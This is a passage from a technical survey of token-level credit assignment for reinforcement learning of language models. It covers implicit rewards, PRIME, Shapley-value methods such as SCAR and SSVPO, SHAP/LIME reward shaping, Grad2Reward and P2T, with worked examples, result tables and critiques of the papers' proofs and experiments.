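|---|---|
| None (one solution per problem) | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own probabilities, no reward training | 45.8 |
| Math-Shepherd, with step labels | 47.8 |
| Implicit rewards, right/wrong labels | 48.4 |
| Implicit rewards, DPO loss | 50.4 |

Math-Shepherd labels each step by sampling continuations and checking their answers. Collecting its data and training it took about 39 times as much computation as the implicit reward model trained on right/wrong labels. Implicit rewards can thus help choose among solutions with relatively little computation. But more than half of the improvement over a single solution came from the untrained model's ordinary probabilities. Choosing between whole solutions also tests the rewards for individual steps only indirectly, and those for individual tokens even less directly.

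Another result in the paper is more direct evidence about the token rewards. The reward model is still a language model, and it solved only 25.8% of MATH-500 after training with the DPO loss and 28.6% after training with right/wrong labels, compared with 45.2% for the reference model. Its next-token probabilities are the reference model's, raised or lowered according to the token rewards, so it should have solved more problems than the reference model if those rewards favoured tokens that lead to correct answers. Evidently, token rewards can add up to a useful score for a sampled solution and still favour the wrong next token elsewhere.

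### PRIME

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use these token rewards in training. Their method, PRIME, starts the policy, the reward model and the reference model as copies of the same language model, so all token rewards are zero at first. In each round, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, a program checks the answers, and the reward model learns from the results. Before subtracting a baseline, each token's credit is

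r_o(y) + Σ_{s≥t} r_φ(yₛ),

where r_o(y) is the checked outcome and the sum runs over the implicit rewards from token t onwards.

PRIME's implicit rewards add to the outcome reward instead of redistributing it. Over a response, they sum to r(y), which is generally not zero, so neither return equivalence nor the shaping theorem applies. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives "let me verify" a bonus of 0.1. In RED, if the phrase did not change the final score, the later tokens would lose the same 0.1. In PRIME, the response keeps the 0.1, and the phrase and every token before it are credited for it.

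*PURE*, a related method, raises this kind of objection to the usual sum of future process rewards. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) summarizes it, summing amplifies errors in the rewards and lets the policy exploit steps that score too high.

As a safeguard, PRIME keeps training the reward model on the policy's latest responses. Cui and colleagues measured how often the reward model scored a correct response above a wrong one. A fixed reward model started with high accuracy but gradually got worse as the policy changed, while the updated ones improved. The updated model that began as a copy of the policy also led to better training than one first trained on 500,000 extra examples.

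However, these updates correct only the total reward of a response, because the gradient of the loss multiplies every token's log-probability gradient by the same factor, β(l − σ(r(y))). The reward model therefore learns from credit shared across all tokens, much as a policy does under GRPO, and can separate useful tokens from useless ones only by comparing many responses. Its benefit is that it retains what it has learned from earlier batches.

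Cui and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on mathematics and programming problems and compared PRIME with RLOO using outcome rewards alone. PRIME raised the final training reward by 6.9% and needed only 40% as many steps to reach RLOO's level. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so PRIME reached that level in about half the time. After 800 steps, its average test accuracy was 3.7 points higher, and with 16 responses per prompt instead of 4, the lead was 4.4 points. PRIME also improved training with PPO, GRPO and a simpler policy-gradient method, REINFORCE. These results are better evidence of a practical benefit than the results for RED, because a program checked the answers.

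It is less clear that accurate token credit produced the benefit. One experiment used the same implicit rewards only as a baseline, which gives token t a credit of r_o(y) − qₜ₋₁. It did much worse than PRIME's version, and Cui and colleagues conclude that the implicit model works better as a source of rewards than as a value function. But the sum of the rewards from token t onwards is r(y) − qₜ₋₁, so PRIME's credit is

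r_o(y) + r(y) − qₜ₋₁.

The two versions differ only by r(y), which is the same for every token in a response, so they rank the tokens within it identically. Comparing them therefore cannot show that this ranking is right. The extra term may help by keeping late tokens' credit from drifting as qₜ₋₁ grows, or by acting as a second score for the whole response.

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) reports that PRIME raised the same starting model's average on six benchmarks from 23.3 to 36.0, but argues that PRIME's token credit depends on how well the reward model learns from outcome labels during training. In their main experiments, neither Yuan and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues compare single-token rewards with the measured change in the policy's chance of success. One could make that comparison by sampling continuations, as one could for RED.

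## Shapley values and other scores from removing tokens

RED credits each token with the change in score when that token is added to the preceding text, so if two parts of a response are useful only together, the later part gets all the credit. Another approach is to delete parts of the finished response in many combinations and calculate each part's contribution from the scores of what remains. The usual formula for this is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game.

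### Averaging over every order

Suppose the players join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which its arrival raises the group's value. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders of joining. If v(S) is the value of a group S and there are N players, player i gets

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

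Suppose a response gives directions in three spans: A is "Turn left at the bank", B is "then right at the church" and C is "Have a nice walk!" Either direction is useless without the other, so A and B are each worth 0 alone and 1 together. C always adds 0.2.

| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
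| C, A, B | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The first row uses the written order, and its numbers are the prefix differences that RED would use. The average instead divides the 1 equally between the two directions.

Leave-one-out, which takes less compute, deletes one span at a time from the full response. Here it gives A and B a credit of 1 each, so the credits sum to 2.2 for a response worth 1.2. When spans duplicate each other, it gives too little credit. If either of two sentences would have earned the point alone, deleting one changes nothing, so both get zero. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) calls this mutual masking and uses Shapley values to avoid it when crediting whole responses in a group. In the two-sentence example, the Shapley value would give each sentence half a point.

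Shapley proved that only his formula meets four conditions, which *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) lists as efficiency, symmetry, nullity and linearity. Efficiency means that the credits add up to the value of the full group minus that of the empty one. Symmetry means that players with equal contributions get equal credit, and nullity means that a player who never changes the value gets none. Linearity means that the credits for a sum of two games are the sums of the credits for each game. These conditions concern only how to divide the values v(S), so they don't guarantee that v(S) is meaningful for a fragment of text, or that a fair division of credit within a finished response is the right signal for the policy that wrote it.

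### SCAR

Cao and colleagues published SCAR (Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards) in May 2025. The players are pieces of the response, and v(S) is the reward model's score when only the pieces in S are kept and empty spaces replace the rest. SCAR sets the value of the empty group to 0, so the Shapley values add up to the response's score R. The last token of each piece receives that piece's Shapley value as a reward, and the other tokens get nothing. A parameter α mixes these rewards with the ordinary final reward, as β does in ABC.

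For very short responses, each token is a player. For longer ones, a parser divides the text into grammatical units such as noun phrases, which become the players, and for responses of many sentences, each sentence can be a player. Using fewer players reduces the number of scores to compute, because the exact formula needs a score for every possible group of players. Three players require 8 scores, and twenty require over a million.

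SCAR reduces the number of scores further with the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. It varies which members of a piece's own group are present, but adds or removes the other groups only as whole blocks, which cuts the number of scores to roughly N². But the choice of groups can change the credit. Suppose a response scores 1 only if all three of its spans, A, B and C, are present. The Shapley value gives each span a third. If B and C form a group, the Owen value averages only over orders in which B and C are adjacent, so A gets a half and B and C get a quarter each.

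In the summarization task, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours when the players were tokens and 7 when they were grammatical spans. The rewards were similar, but Cao and colleagues compared only one run of each version because repeating the token version would have taken too much computing time. For the same computing time, the span version learned faster than ABC and the token version learned more slowly.

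SCAR can also penalize part of a good response. In the film review that ABC could only reward, SCAR gives "disturbing" −0.5, "powerful" +2.2 and "moving" +4.0. However, it gives the largest penalty, −1.8, to "sit" in "to sit through", which is hard to explain as a judgement of that word.

Cao and colleagues repeat ABC's sentiment and dialogue tasks. For summarization, they had trouble reproducing the earlier results and switched to a one-billion-parameter Pythia model with a reward model of the same size. The table shows average scores on test prompts.

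| Task | Standard PPO | Uniform spreading | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summarization | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

SCAR clearly beat uniform spreading in all three tasks, so its lead is better evidence than ABC's that the credit is informative. In the sentiment task, SCAR also reached higher rewards than standard PPO at the same distance from the starting model. The error figures may not measure variation between runs, because five separate training runs would almost never agree to within 0.00.

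The summarization gain also looks smaller when a separate model judges the summaries. Under the usual formula for training on preferences, a response that scores 2.75 points higher should win about 94% of comparisons. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, SCAR's summaries beat those of standard PPO only 61.2% of the time. Much of the gain may come from features that the reward model overvalues, though this comparison is rough because it uses averages. In dialogue, the 0.38-point lead implies a win rate of about 59%, close to the 56.3% measured with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

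### What equal totals leave open

Theorem 3.1 in SCAR states that SCAR's rewards have the same optimal policies as the original reward. The proof begins with the shaping theorem but does not construct a potential. Instead, it shows that every response keeps its total reward. This is RUDDER's return equivalence, and it is enough to prove the theorem.

No potential exists in general, because a span's Shapley value depends on what comes after it. Return to the directions and suppose the model has written A, "Turn left at the bank". It can continue with B, which completes the directions and brings the score to 1. Or it can write "You can also follow the signs", which earns 0.6 with or without A. (C adds the same amount in both cases, so it doesn't matter here.)

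| Second span | Score | A's share | Reward left for the second span |
|---|---|---|---|
| "then right at the church" | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "You can also follow the signs" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The better continuation gets less credit because its contribution is split with A. As with ABC, the optimal policy stays the same, but the update at this point favours the signs even with full reward-to-go, and more samples would not remove the error. With α = 0.8, which SCAR used in the sentiment and dialogue tasks, both spans would get 0.6. For summarization, SCAR used α = 1.

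### SHAP and LIME with tuned weights

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, combine attributions from two standard methods for explaining a network's output. SHAP estimates Shapley values for the inputs. LIME hides various subsets of the inputs, records the resulting outputs, and fits a linear formula to them. Both describe the score as

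score ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M,

where zᵢ is 1 if token i is present and 0 if it is hidden, and φᵢ is the token's attribution.

The method turns the attributions into positive shares that sum to one, using the softmax function, and multiplies them by the score R:

rᵢ = w₁ · softmax(φ)ᵢ · R, plus w₂R if i is the last token.

The weights sum to one. With several kinds of attribution, such as SHAP, LIME and the reward model's attention, each has its own weight.

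Bayesian optimization chooses the weights over 25 trials. Each trial trains the policy with PPO on 80 examples under one setting of the weights, then measures the average reward on validation prompts. The optimizer keeps a statistical model of how this average depends on the weights and uses the model to pick the next setting to try. A full training run then uses the best weights.

The softmax makes all shares positive, which discards much of what removing tokens can reveal. It also reverses the credit when a response has a negative score. Suppose three tokens have attributions of +1, 0 and −3 and the score is −2. Their shares are 72%, 27% and 1%, so with w₁ = 1 the most helpful token gets a reward of −1.44 and the harmful one only −0.03. Average scores in the experiments were between 4 and 7, so negative scores may have been rare.

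Koo and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model on the helpfulness dialogues that Chan and colleagues used, and a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. The table shows the reward-model score on test prompts and the percentage of the time that GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model to the starting model, corrected for length.

| Method | Helpfulness score | Win rate | UltraFeedback score | Win rate |
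|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.40 | – | 4.34 | – |
| Standard PPO | 5.94 | 48.7 | 4.35 | 57.6 |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4 | 4.42 | 61.4 |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0 | 4.46 | 53.8 |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.4 | 4.46 | 59.2 |
| SHAP, tuned | 5.99 | 55.8 | 4.37 | 60.8 |
| LIME, tuned | 6.26 | 57.6 | 4.37 | 56.7 |
| SHAP + LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.3 | 4.51 | 64.8 |
| SHAP + LIME + attention, tuned | 5.74 | 51.0 | 4.44 | 59.6 |

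Without tuning, SHAP and LIME did not clearly beat attention. The tuned combination of the two scored highest in three of the four columns, but this is weak evidence that it assigned credit more accurately. Adding attention lowered its helpfulness score to 5.74, below standard PPO, although the search could have given attention a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that 25 trials may be too few. Each trial also resumes from the best checkpoint so far, so a later trial can look better because the policy has trained for longer, regardless of the weights being tested. Koo and colleagues did not test spreading the reward uniformly across tokens.

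### Additive attributions and the optimal policy

Koo and colleagues claim that any additive attribution method leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Their proof defines the potential as the sum of the attributions up to the present token, multiplied by a weight. This potential fails the conditions of the shaping theorem for the same reasons as ABC's. In their illustration, the words of "I like apples" get attributions of about 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17. The prefix "I like" then has a potential of 0.94, but a different last word would change that value. The potential also ends at 2.1 instead of zero.

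The general claim is also false. Attributions add up to the score minus φ₀, and LIME's do so only approximately. If the sum is 0.3 too high whenever a response contains a bulleted list, training on the raw attributions rewards lists and can change which policy is best.

Their actual formula avoids this problem because the softmax shares always sum to one. Every response therefore keeps a total reward of R, and return equivalence preserves the optimal policy. This follows from the softmax rather than from the additivity of the attributions, since any positive numbers passed through it would also give shares that sum to one. The shares still depend on later text, so the problem with the directions described above remains.

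### Reordering the steps of a solution

*SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies Shapley values to mathematical reasoning, with the steps of a solution as the players. The method inserts the steps in different orders to form alternative chains, and a step's sequential Shapley value is its marginal contribution across these chains. Steps with zero credit are candidates for removal, and removing them shortens the solutions.

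SSVPO did better than GRPO, RLOO and three other methods on seven benchmarks. Its largest gain in accuracy was 11.6%, and its solutions used up to 18.1% fewer tokens. These are best cases, so the typical gain may be much smaller. Shorter solutions may also improve training on their own, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from better credit assignment.

VinePPO, one of the methods in that comparison, samples new continuations instead of redistributing the existing reward. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes the policy writing several continuations from the point before a step and several from the point after it. The step's advantage comes from the difference between the two groups' average rewards.

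Averaging over orders can give different scores because it doesn't account for earlier steps making later ones possible. Suppose a solution consists of a derivation and a line stating the result. The model has a 20% chance of a correct answer with neither, 90% with the derivation alone, and 100% with the result, with or without the derivation.

| Step | Credit in the written order | Shapley value |
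|---|---|---|
| Derivation | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Result | 0.1 | 0.45 |

The Shapley value is higher for the result than for the derivation, although the model probably could not have written the result without the derivation. If a method uses these values as token weights, it reinforces the easy step more than the decisive one. With full reward-to-go, the derivation would also get credit for the result that follows it, for a total of 0.8. SSVPO has this problem to the extent that its alternative chains move conclusions ahead of their derivations.

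### Scoring text with gaps

A response with many spans removed resembles the complete responses in a reward model's training data even less than RED's prefixes do. Shapley values depend heavily on such text. With 20 spans, a random order puts a given span among the first ten half of the time, so half of the comparisons used to compute its credit include at most nine other spans. Leave-one-out uses text much closer to normal, but it has the problems with pairs and duplicates described above.

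Errors from this source can be systematic. Suppose a reward model deducts 0.1 for every blank position, and a response is split into spans of 10, 2 and 2 tokens. In SCAR's scheme, where the empty group is worth 0 by definition, the deduction changes the three credits by about +0.53, −0.27 and −0.27. The long span gains only because it fills more blanks. Longer spans would gain in the same way in every response, so averaging over responses would not remove the error.

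Koo and colleagues found that almost all their methods gave much of the credit to the last token, and they suspect this is because the reward model learned to read the score there. Hiding that token probably interferes with reading the score as well as removing a word.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they assume the reward model can score partial text, which may not hold for programs that check only the final answer. Deleting any line except the last from a solution does not change such a program's verdict, so the last line, which contains the answer, gets all the credit. *SmartThinker* (2025) instead deletes a reasoning step and measures the change in the model's probability of the correct answer. This gives a graded result, but it can still undervalue a step whose result is repeated later.

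### The choice of replacement

Replacing the missing words with plausible ones produces more natural text, but it also changes what the credit measures. For example, suppose the players are "not" and "bad" in "The film was not bad". When a player is missing, its position can be filled with a blank or with the word that the policy would be most likely to write there, such as "very" for "not" and "good" for "bad".

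| Words kept | Score with blanks | Score with likely words |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 2.0 ("very good") |
| "not" | −0.5 | −1.0 ("not good") |
| "bad" | −1.5 | −2.0 ("very bad") |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Credit for "not"** | +1.0 | 0 |
| **Credit for "bad"** | 0 | −1.0 |

Both calculations are correct. The review scores one point higher than no text would, and that gain is due entirely to "not". It scores one point lower than what the policy usually writes, and that loss is due to "bad". The second comparison resembles an advantage, which also measures a choice against the policy's average.

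In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) points out that different replacements, and different rules for continuing the text, define different quantities, so a paper should state which quantity its credit scores estimate. Zhang adds that to measure the effect of a choice without bias, one has to restore the exact state before the choice, try both the actual action and the alternative, and continue from each with the same policy and scorer.

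*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) replaces removed actions with samples from a baseline policy. Cao and colleagues likewise say that v(S) should ideally be the expected reward when the policy rewrites everything outside S, and they describe blanks as a practical approximation. The ideal is hard to compute because a language model writes from left to right and cannot easily fill a gap to fit the words after it. The ideal would also keep later words that depended on the removed ones. For example, the policy would seldom have written "bad" after "very". VinePPO's continuations meet Zhang's conditions more closely because nothing after the step stays fixed.

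*SAVOIR* (2026) combines sampled continuations with Shapley values to credit single utterances in social role-play conversations. Compared with credit assigned by a language model's own judgement, this raised the score for reaching a conversation's goal by 7.5%. Sampled continuations alone raised it by 3.1%, and Shapley values based on the final outcome raised it by 4.2%. The 4.2% may only show that spreading credit evenly works better than the language model's judgement, though the paper takes it as support for Shapley values. As described, that version gives every group of utterances the same value, the final outcome. If the empty group is worth zero, the Shapley values then split the outcome equally among the utterances.

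Another way to avoid gaps in the text is to change the model instead. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) makes targeted changes to the model's parameters and measures the effect on its confidence in the answer. The text stays natural, but the altered model may also behave in ways that it never does in training.

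## Grad2Reward and P2T: gradients of a judge or reward model

Deleting tokens to measure their effect is slow, because the scoring model has to process the response again after every deletion. A faster estimate uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to small changes in each token's input. One backward pass through the network computes them for every token. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients from a language model that judges responses. P2T (Process-to-Token), the method in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, uses gradients from a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps.

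### From a verdict to token rewards

Grad2Reward is for open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. Each question comes with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The method applies the following steps to every response and criterion.

1. The judge gets the question, the response and the criterion, and writes a verdict token z, either "true" or "false". If the verdict is "true", the response earns the criterion's weight w. Otherwise it earns nothing.
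2. If the response has met the criterion, a backward pass computes the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to each response token's embedding eₜ, the vector that represents the token at the judge's input: gₜ = ∇ log p(z | question, response, criterion).
3. The inner product of gradient and embedding gives each token an attribution, bₜ = gₜ · eₜ.
4. A softmax turns the attributions into positive shares that sum to one: αₜ = exp(bₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(bₖ/τ). The temperature τ sets how strongly the shares differ.
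5. The token's reward is its share of the weight, rₜ = αₜw.

When there are several criteria, the method sums a token's rewards across them and divides by the sum of the positive weights. The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, a setup Zhang and colleagues call self-judging. They expect it to work because language models are often better at evaluating answers than at writing them.

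Suppose the criterion is "tells the user to see a doctor", with a weight of 1, and the response is "See a doctor maybe".

| Token | Attribution b | Share, τ = 1 | Share, τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | +0.5 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| a | 0 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| doctor | +1.5 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| maybe | −1.0 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The word "maybe" made the judge less certain that the response met the criterion, but the softmax still gives the word a positive share of the reward, almost a fifth at τ = 5. The shares therefore depend heavily on τ, which the paper's list of training settings does not include.

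A token can get a negative reward only from a criterion with a negative weight, such as "is overly verbose". If a response meets one criterion with weight 5 and another with weight −3, a token with 5% of the attribution for the first and 50% for the second gets (5 × 0.05 − 3 × 0.5)/5 = −0.25. Grad2Reward can therefore penalize part of a good response if the rubric lists the fault. When a response fails to meet a desirable criterion, the method computes no attribution, so it does not identify the tokens that caused the failure.

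### The Taylor argument

The product gₜ · eₜ comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its tangent. Let F(e₁, …, e_T) be the log-probability of the verdict. If each embedding changes by a small amount Δₜ, then

F(e₁ + Δ₁, …, e_T + Δ_T) ≈ F(e₁, …, e_T) + Σₜ gₜ · Δₜ.

Setting Δₜ = −eₜ turns every embedding into zeros, and rearranging gives

F(e₁, …, e_T) − F(0, …, 0) ≈ Σₜ gₜ · eₜ.

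Each attribution is one token's share of the difference between the judge's log-probability for the actual response and its log-probability for a response made of zeros.

The approximation is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a whole response with zeros is a large change. Suppose two words help only together, so that F = x₁x₂, where each x is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, both gradients are 1, so the attributions add up to 2, but the true difference is 1. Leave-one-out also gives a total of 2, because removing either word reduces F from 1 to 0. Attributions can also be much too small when the judge's probability is already close to 1, because small changes to the response then barely affect its log-probability.

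The sum of the contributions approximates a difference in log-probability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it approximates the sequence reward, relative to a constant, but that reward is the criterion's weight. The reference value F(0, …, 0) is not constant either, because it can vary with the question, the criterion and the number of tokens. The softmax discards the sum in any case, because the shares it produces always add up to one. The Taylor argument therefore gives some reason to trust the ranking of the tokens, but not the sizes of their shares.

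### The advantage of each token

The training algorithm is a version of GRPO with a separate advantage for each token. It computes each token's reward-to-go, subtracts the mean of these values over all tokens of all responses in the group, and divides by their standard deviation.

If a group has two four-token responses with rewards of 1 and 0, and each reward is split equally among the tokens, then each token in the successful response gets 0.25. The rewards-to-go are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 in the successful response and all 0 in the failed one. Over the whole group, their mean is 2.5/8 = 0.3125 and their standard deviation is about 0.37.

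| Position | Reward-to-go, successful response | Minus the mean | Advantage | Advantage, failed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | +0.6875 | +1.86 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 0.75 | +0.4375 | +1.18 | −0.85 |
| 3 | 0.50 | +0.1875 | +0.51 | −0.85 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.0625 | −0.17 | −0.85 |

The last token of the successful response gets a negative advantage, which is mostly noise rather than misplaced credit. The mean acts as a baseline, because any other token in that position would also have lost 0.3125. A separate baseline for each position would be less noisy. For the last position it would be 0.125, which gives advantages of +0.125 and −0.125 before scaling.

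The mean includes the response's own tokens, so it depends slightly on what the model wrote, though less in larger groups. The experiments use groups of eight. A second version of the method, based on RLOO, avoids this by averaging only over the other responses. In the example, the successful response would then have a baseline of 0 and keep its credits of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

The reward-to-go causes a more serious problem. If the fourth token alone decides whether the response succeeds, ordinary GRPO gives the right choice 1 more than the wrong one, before scaling. With the reward-to-go, the right choice gets only 0.25 more, because three quarters of the reward went to earlier tokens and is left out of the sum. In a 500-token response with equal shares, the last token would get 1/500 of the reward. More samples do not correct this, because the earlier tokens' rewards depend on the final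 choice and so aren't true past rewards.

An accurate attribution would solve the problem by giving the whole reward to the fourth token. The first token gets credit for the full reward whatever the shares are, so the quality of the attribution matters most for tokens late in the response.

As with ABC, redistributing the reward doesn't change which policy is best, but each token's share depends on the finished text, so an update can favour the worse of two continuations.

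### Grad2Reward's results on open-ended tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and two Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion. They used two medical datasets, HealthBench and RaR-Medicine, and two academic ones, ResearchQA and RaR-Science. Each dataset has 500 test questions, and a larger model not used in training graded the answers. One comparison method, RuscaRL, also gives one reward per response but uses the rubric to guide what the model tries during training.

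The table shows the results for the smallest model. The two "gradient size" rows come from a separate experiment that replaces gₜ · eₜ with the length of the gradient vector, measured as the sum of its entries' absolute values (L1) or as Euclidean length (L2).

| Training method | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
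| GRPO | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 | 41.7 |
| RuscaRL | 40.7 | 34.3 | 53.9 | 44.1 | 43.3 |
| Gradient size, L1 | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 | 41.3 |
| Gradient size, L2 | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 | 41.9 |
| Grad2Reward | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 44.6 |

Grad2Reward beat GRPO in all 24 comparisons, which covered every dataset and all three models, each scored by two graders from different developers. The average lead was 2.8 points with the first grader and 2.3 with the second. On HealthBench and RaR-Medicine, Grad2Reward reached GRPO's level in 1.7 to 1.9 times fewer steps. It beat RuscaRL in 20 of 24 comparisons. The tables do not show how much the scores vary between runs, so the smallest leads (0.4 points over GRPO on ResearchQA with the 3B model) may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a lead over GRPO in all 24 comparisons.

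The reason Grad2Reward does better is less clear, because giving each token its own reward was not enough to improve on GRPO. Compared with the model that GRPO trained, both gradient-size variants win on RaR-Medicine and ResearchQA, lose on HealthBench and RaR-Science, and have about the same average. Zhang and colleagues report that both variants clearly beat GRPO, and they take this as evidence that token rewards from gradients are better than a single reward. But the "Vanilla-GRPO" row in that experiment repeats the untrained model's scores from the main results.

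This correction somewhat strengthens the case for gₜ · eₜ, because it did about three points better than the gradient-size variants under the same training algorithm. But attributions on different scales produce very different shares after the same softmax. The L1 length of a vector is never smaller than its L2 length and is usually much larger, so the L1 shares may be far more concentrated. Some of the three points may therefore come from how evenly the reward was spread instead of which tokens received most of it. A version with equal shares would help separate these explanations, but the experiments do not include one.

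The choice of judge made little difference. Replacing the judge, a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, with a 30-billion-parameter model raised the HealthBench score from 44.5 to 45.9. Across three alternative judges and all four datasets, no score changed by more than 1.8 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can supply its own feedback. But a much larger judge would presumably base its verdicts on better reasons, so the small differences could also mean that the accuracy of the tokens' shares of the reward matters little.

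With self-judging, the credit cannot reflect mistakes the judge doesn't notice. The paper presents an answer about malaria drugs as an example of factual accuracy, but one line of the answer states that chloroquine does not work against *Plasmodium falciparum*, a major malaria parasite, and a later line describes the drug as effective against most strains of malaria.

The advantage over GRPO partly carried over to other tests. A model trained on RaR-Medicine scored 42.1 on HealthBench, compared with 37.6 for GRPO. Zhang and colleagues also cite a score of 26.1 against 24.7 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-choice science questions, but both scores are close to the 25 expected from guessing.

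### Grad2Reward on mathematics

For mathematics, an outcome reward model replaces the judge and gives the whole solution a score V. The gradient of V determines each token's share, and the shares sum to 1. The last token also receives V itself. In the paper's text, the shares are multiplied by V, so a response's total reward is 2V. In its algorithm, they are not multiplied by V, so the total is V + 1. Both versions rank responses by total reward in the same order, but they can lead to different updates. In the algorithm's version, a response with a score of zero still receives a total reward of 1.

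The comparison covers three methods that train a process reward model on labelled steps. All the policies start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME25 | AIME24 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURE | 76.0 | 30.8 | 36.7 | 13.3 | 26.6 | 70.0 |
| Standard process reward model | 71.6 | 36.3 | 32.5 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 57.5 |
| PQM | 72.0 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 52.5 |
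| Grad2Reward | 77.6 | 36.7 | 38.3 | 16.6 | 26.6 | 65.0 |

Grad2Reward scored highest on four tests and tied with PURE on a fifth. The AIME tests have only 30 problems each, so Grad2Reward's lead on AIME25 is just one problem.

The table has no row for GRPO or for RLOO with the outcome score alone, so it cannot show whether splitting the score among tokens helped. The omission matters because, in the P2T paper's experiments, plain GRPO raised the same starting model to 81.8 on MATH-500 and 41.9 on OlympiadBench, both higher than Grad2Reward's scores. Those experiments used different training data and test settings, so they do not show that GRPO is better.

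### P2T: replacing a token with a null token

P2T starts from a simpler question: how much would the reward change if one token had no content? The influence of token i is

Iᵢ = R(E) − R(E with eᵢ replaced by e_∅),

where E is the sequence of embeddings, R is the process reward model's score and e_∅ is the embedding of a "null" token. This is leave-one-out with a filler in the gap. Computed exactly, it would require one more run of the reward model for every token. P2T instead uses the same tangent approximation as Grad2Reward:

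Iᵢ ≈ ∇R(E) · (eᵢ − e_∅),

where the gradient is with respect to eᵢ.

If the null embedding were all zeros, this would be Grad2Reward's attribution applied to a different score. But P2T needs the approximation to hold only for one replacement at a time, which is a weaker assumption than Grad2Reward's. In the example with F = x₁x₂, removing either word lowers F by 1, so both gradient estimates are correct. The double counting arises only from adding them.

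P2T uses the reward model's padding token as the null token. The version of *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* in the CVPR 2026 proceedings describes this token as designed to have no meaning. A revised version, dated October 2026, acknowledges that in Qwen-based models the token also marks the ends of documents in pre-training. Both versions report the following average scores on seven mathematics tests with different null embeddings.

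| Null embedding | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8 |
| Mean of the vocabulary | 52.5 |
| All zeros | 51.4 |
| Token that ends a response | 50.3 |

The last one probably does worst because the end of a response is relevant to its quality, so inserting the token adds information instead of removing it. Grad2Reward's reference point, all zeros, scored 2.4 points below the padding token. As with Shapley values, the choice of replacement changes what the credit measures.

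### Three ways to use the influences

P2T adds a bonus to each token on top of the step's full reward. In the proceedings version, the token reward is

rᵢ = R + ω · R · exp(Iᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Iⱼ),

with ω = 0.6. The proceedings paper claims that these rewards add up to the original reward R. They don't, because each of the N tokens already gets the whole of R, so the sum is (N + ω)R.

The revised version replaces the softmax with each token's share of the absolute influence within its step:

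rᵢ = R + η · R · |Iᵢ| / Σⱼ |Iⱼ|,

with η = 0.5. It also tests a signed variant, in which the bonus is positive for tokens that raise the step's score and negative for those that lower it. The formulas treat harmful tokens very differently. Suppose a step has three tokens with influences of +0.2, 0 and −0.2, and its score is either +0.8 or −0.8.

| Influence | Softmax, good step | Softmax, bad step | Absolute, good step | Absolute, bad step | Signed, good step | Signed, bad step |
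|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| 0 | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
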